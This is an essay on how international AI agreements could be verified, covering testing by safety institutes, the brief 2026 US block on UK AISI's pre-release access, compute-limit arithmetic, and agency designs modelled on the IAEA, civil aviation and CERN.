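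Small samples add to the uncertainty. If two institutes each drew their own 156 tasks and tested a model whose true pass rate was 46 per cent, their results could differ by 11 percentage points by chance. A treaty threshold of 50 per cent would then be unreliable, because one institute could find the model above it and the other below.

In a better experiment, two institutes would receive the same model and the same short description of a danger, and each would design its own test without seeing the other's. If one institute were American and the other Chinese, their governments would learn whether they could rely on each other's results. Using an openly available model would keep secrets out of the experiment.

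### Who lets the testers in

The members avoided a political problem in the first two exercises by testing open-weight models. The models that matter most for a red line are ones developers have not yet released, and institutes outside the United States can test most of these only if American companies let them.

That arrangement proved fragile in late September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic and others to stop giving UK AISI their new models before release. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which relays British and American reports, attributes the request to the administration's view that the United States should check the systems first because their developers are American. The companies did not object, and Anthropic limited the institute's access to a new version of Mythos.

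The administration reversed its decision after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The Telegraph broke the news on 11 October, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, and Narayan confirmed it the next day. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that anyone relying on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

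The American government could reasonably want a model like Mythos secured before foreigners used it. But outside testers can often work through a connection to the developer's computers, without receiving a copy of the model. Washington could also have asked to test first without asking companies to deny Britain access in the meantime.

The block lasted only about two weeks, but it affected the world's best-funded testing institute and one of America's closest allies. Kenya's institute would have had far less to bargain with. Adan and colleagues argue that testers are independent only if they can choose their methods and publish freely, have the means to run and repeat tests, and can count on being able to continue. UK AISI has plenty of skill and money, but it could not count on being able to continue.

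Governments have since praised outside testing without giving anyone the right to carry it out. Libnanews reported that at Macron's remote meeting in November, governments and seven companies supported independent evaluations covering malicious use and loss of control. It also reported that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of his country's institute. A law in the developer's home country would be a firmer basis for outside testing. It could require developers to admit approved foreign testers on conditions known in advance.

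### What an outsider could verify

Testing shows what a model can do, but verifying an agreement also requires evidence that a country has no other models or training runs that the agreement prohibits. The scientists at Venice grouped verification methods into audits, software records and features built into chips, according to Noema.

| Subject | What an outside party could check | What would remain uncertain |
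|---|---|---|
| Chips | How many leave the few factories that make them, and where they are now | Where older chips went before anyone kept records |
| Power use | Whether a site draws enough electricity for a large training run | What its chips are computing |
| Training runs | Whether the developer's records match the work, by repeating parts of it | Whether there were other runs |
| Test results | Whether a second tester gets the same score from the same model | What the model would do in situations that nobody tested |

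To rely on test results, inspectors also need to know that the model they tested is the one customers use. The developer can give them a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the weights, without sharing the weights themselves. Inspectors can later compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use, provided they trust the computer that calculates the fingerprints.

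Checking a training run takes more work. Suppose a developer divides its records into 1,000 parts, and ten of them misstate what the developer did. Inspectors who repeat 100 parts at random have about a 65 per cent chance of picking at least one of the ten. In the inspection game described at the start, the penalty for cheating would then have to exceed about 1.5 points to make caution the better choice. But repeating a tenth of a very large run takes a lot of computing. If the inspectors could repeat only ten parts, their chance of discovery would fall to about 10 per cent, and the penalty would have to exceed 10 points in a game whose best outcome is worth 4.

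Inspections cannot establish what a government intends to do with a model or what its researchers know. Because a model is a file, inspectors could confirm that a developer had deleted one copy, but not that no other copy existed. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Agreements about building large models are therefore easier to verify than agreements about deleting them.

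### The arithmetic of a computing limit

Many proposals would limit the number of calculations in a training run, because large runs need equipment that is hard to overlook. Take a limit of 10^26 operations and chips that each deliver 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so each chip completes

4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 operations.

Dividing 10^26 by this figure gives about 29,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the site draws about 40 megawatts, enough for more than 30,000 American homes. It needs a large building, a heavy grid connection and a lot of cooling, all of which leave traces in public records and satellite images. A rule should count operations and not just chips, because fewer chips can do the same work if they run for longer.

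The difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, though the true figure could be anywhere from about five to 14. At the middle estimate, and with no improvement in the chips, the requirements for one fixed level of ability would fall like this:

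| | Operations | Chips for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| After two years | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 5 MW |
| After four years | 1.6 × 10^24 | 450 | 0.6 MW |

A limit on training compute that caught a dangerous model at first would miss an equally dangerous one two years later, and after four years the equipment needed to train such a model would fit in a corner of an ordinary data centre. Better chips would shorten these times. Developers also improve models after the main training run and let them compute for longer before they answer, and a limit on training may not count either.

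Governments could lower the limit every year, but they would then have to inspect more and more sites, including universities and companies with no interest in frontier AI. A fixed limit still helps, because frontier developers also use the efficient methods and without a limit would combine them with even larger training runs. It cannot permanently prevent any level of ability, but it delays each new one, which gives scientists more time to write tests and safeguards.

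### How ready are the methods?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), among the most detailed studies of the question, considers rules for developers that use thousands of advanced chips. It identifies six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features inside the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as programmes for whistleblowers. Using several methods matters more than perfecting any one of them. If the six were fully independent and each had only a 30 per cent chance of exposing a breach, together they would have an 88 per cent chance.

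Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually verify compliance in this way, but that many of the technologies still have to be built or tested against determined opponents. They also warn that the same tools could help whoever controls them to concentrate power. For example, a chip that reports what it is computing could help inspectors, but it could also help a government watch its critics.

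*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), from MIRI, agrees that many of the ideal tools don't exist yet, but points out that inspectors can often manage with fewer of them if they can walk through a data centre, interview its staff and look at its records. On this view, governments could begin verification before those tools are ready, but they would have to let foreign inspectors in.

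In November 2025 MIRI went further with a draft agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 operations. About 290 of the chips in the example above could complete such a run in 100 days, so the draft also requires owners to register clusters of more than 16 advanced chips. Its designers believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, though they concede that the political will is missing and that progress in AI could undermine it. Their judgement deserves some caution, because an organisation that campaigns for a halt has a strong incentive to believe one can be verified, and nobody has tried to track chips on this scale.

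The studies therefore disagree more about how much intrusion governments would accept while the technology matures than about the technology itself. A trial would help more than another estimate, and two friendly governments could run one by each declaring a data centre, letting the other's inspectors check it for three months, and publishing what the inspectors missed.

### Three designs for an agency

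The Venice scientists and the signatories of the October 2026 letter on containment both wanted an international body, but neither decided what it should look like. Most proposals are based partly on one of three existing organisations.

Countries declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Its inspectors count, seal and film the material, and compare what they find with the declarations. An AI version would inspect large data centres and the records of training runs. States would give up a good deal of privacy in exchange for evidence about their rivals that they couldn't get by asking. However, the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites the IAEA may inspect, and their weapons are off limits. An AI agency on those terms would let the leading AI powers limit its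 inspections, even though they are the countries it would be created to monitor.

Civil aviation offers a lighter model, in which an international body checks regulators. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions rather than individual companies or models. Each country would write and enforce its own rules, and the organization would check whether they met a common standard. Certified countries would refuse to import goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling advanced chips to those countries.

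Aviation shows how this can put pressure on a country. In May 2021 the American aviation authority decided that Mexico's regulator did not meet international standards. Mexican airlines kept their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until September 2023, when the regulator had improved. Foreign inspectors never had to take over Mexico's airlines. But the pressure worked because Mexico needed the American market, and few countries could put the same pressure on Washington or Beijing. The United States would also have to create a regulator for others to certify, since the safety measures its developers accepted in September 2026 are voluntary.

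CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the model for building shared research facilities. Twelve countries founded it in the 1950s because none of them could easily afford large particle accelerators alone. Finlay cites it as proof of what nations can do when they share scientific infrastructure. A joint AI laboratory could study safety on models that its members own, so they would no longer depend on companies for access. The cost is within reach. At 30,000 dollars each, the 29,000 chips in the example would cost about 870 million dollars, and CERN spends somewhat more than a billion Swiss francs a year.

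But CERN's founders agreed to publish its results and to do no military work. If an AI laboratory published a frontier model, everyone would have access to it, including the people a red line is meant to stop. If it kept the model secret, its members would have to trust each other with it. Either way, the laboratory would be one more frontier developer unless members closed or restricted their own programmes, a far larger concession than contributing money. A laboratory that worked only on tests and safeguards would avoid most of these problems.

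| | Inspection (IAEA) | Certification (civil aviation) | Joint laboratory (CERN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states give up | Privacy of data centres and training records | Freedom to regulate below a common standard | Money and, in the strong version, their own frontier programmes |
| What they gain | Evidence about rivals | Access to markets and chips; fewer conflicting rules | Shared models, computers and expertise |
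| Who does the checking | International inspectors | National regulators, whom the agency audits | Staff of the laboratory |
| Main weakness | The strongest states may exempt themselves | A dishonest regulator; little pressure on large countries | Secrets, and one more competitor |

The designs can be combined. Certification suits the many countries that mainly use AI, while the United States and China could also inspect each other to verify the few limits they care about most.

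### Secrecy, delay and the nuclear analogy

Inspectors can sometimes check compliance without seeing the secrets that companies and armies want to protect. Chatham House reported that China cannot accept checks that expose model weights and training processes, and American laboratories are unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors. Under the 1987 treaty that banned medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years. They measured large shipments leaving the gate and could X-ray part of a missile to rule out a banned type, but they never entered the workshops. Soviet inspectors did the same outside a factory in Utah. An AI inspector could watch a test run on a sealed computer and take away only the score.

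The reply is weaker for military AI. Armed forces would want to exempt some data centres from any agreement, which would leave doubt about what was inside those sites. Missiles were easier to verify because an inspector could recognise one.

Critics also say that AI is nothing like uranium. Uranium and plutonium are scarce, and a bomb needs a known minimum amount of one or the other, which inspectors can weigh. A model costs almost nothing to copy, and nobody knows how small a dangerous one could be. The critics are right about models, but it makes more sense to compare AI chips with uranium enrichment plants. Both are expensive and difficult to make, and both use a lot of electricity. This comparison is also limited, because chips mostly do harmless work, from weather forecasts to video games, and the amount of computing that a dangerous model requires keeps falling.

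Finally, agencies take years to create and strengthen, and frontier AI may change radically in that time. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and it opened in 1957. It got much stronger inspection powers only in 1997, after inspectors had missed a secret nuclear programme in Iraq.

Governments have started inspections and set up organisations faster when they wanted to. Inspections under the missile treaty began less than seven months after its signature. The countries that met in Chicago in December 1944 to agree on a civil aviation convention set up a provisional organisation that was at work by the following summer, although their parliaments took until 1947 to ratify the convention. An AI agency could also start provisionally, with staff on loan from the institutes that already test together, but its founders would have to decide at the outset whether to invite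 China.
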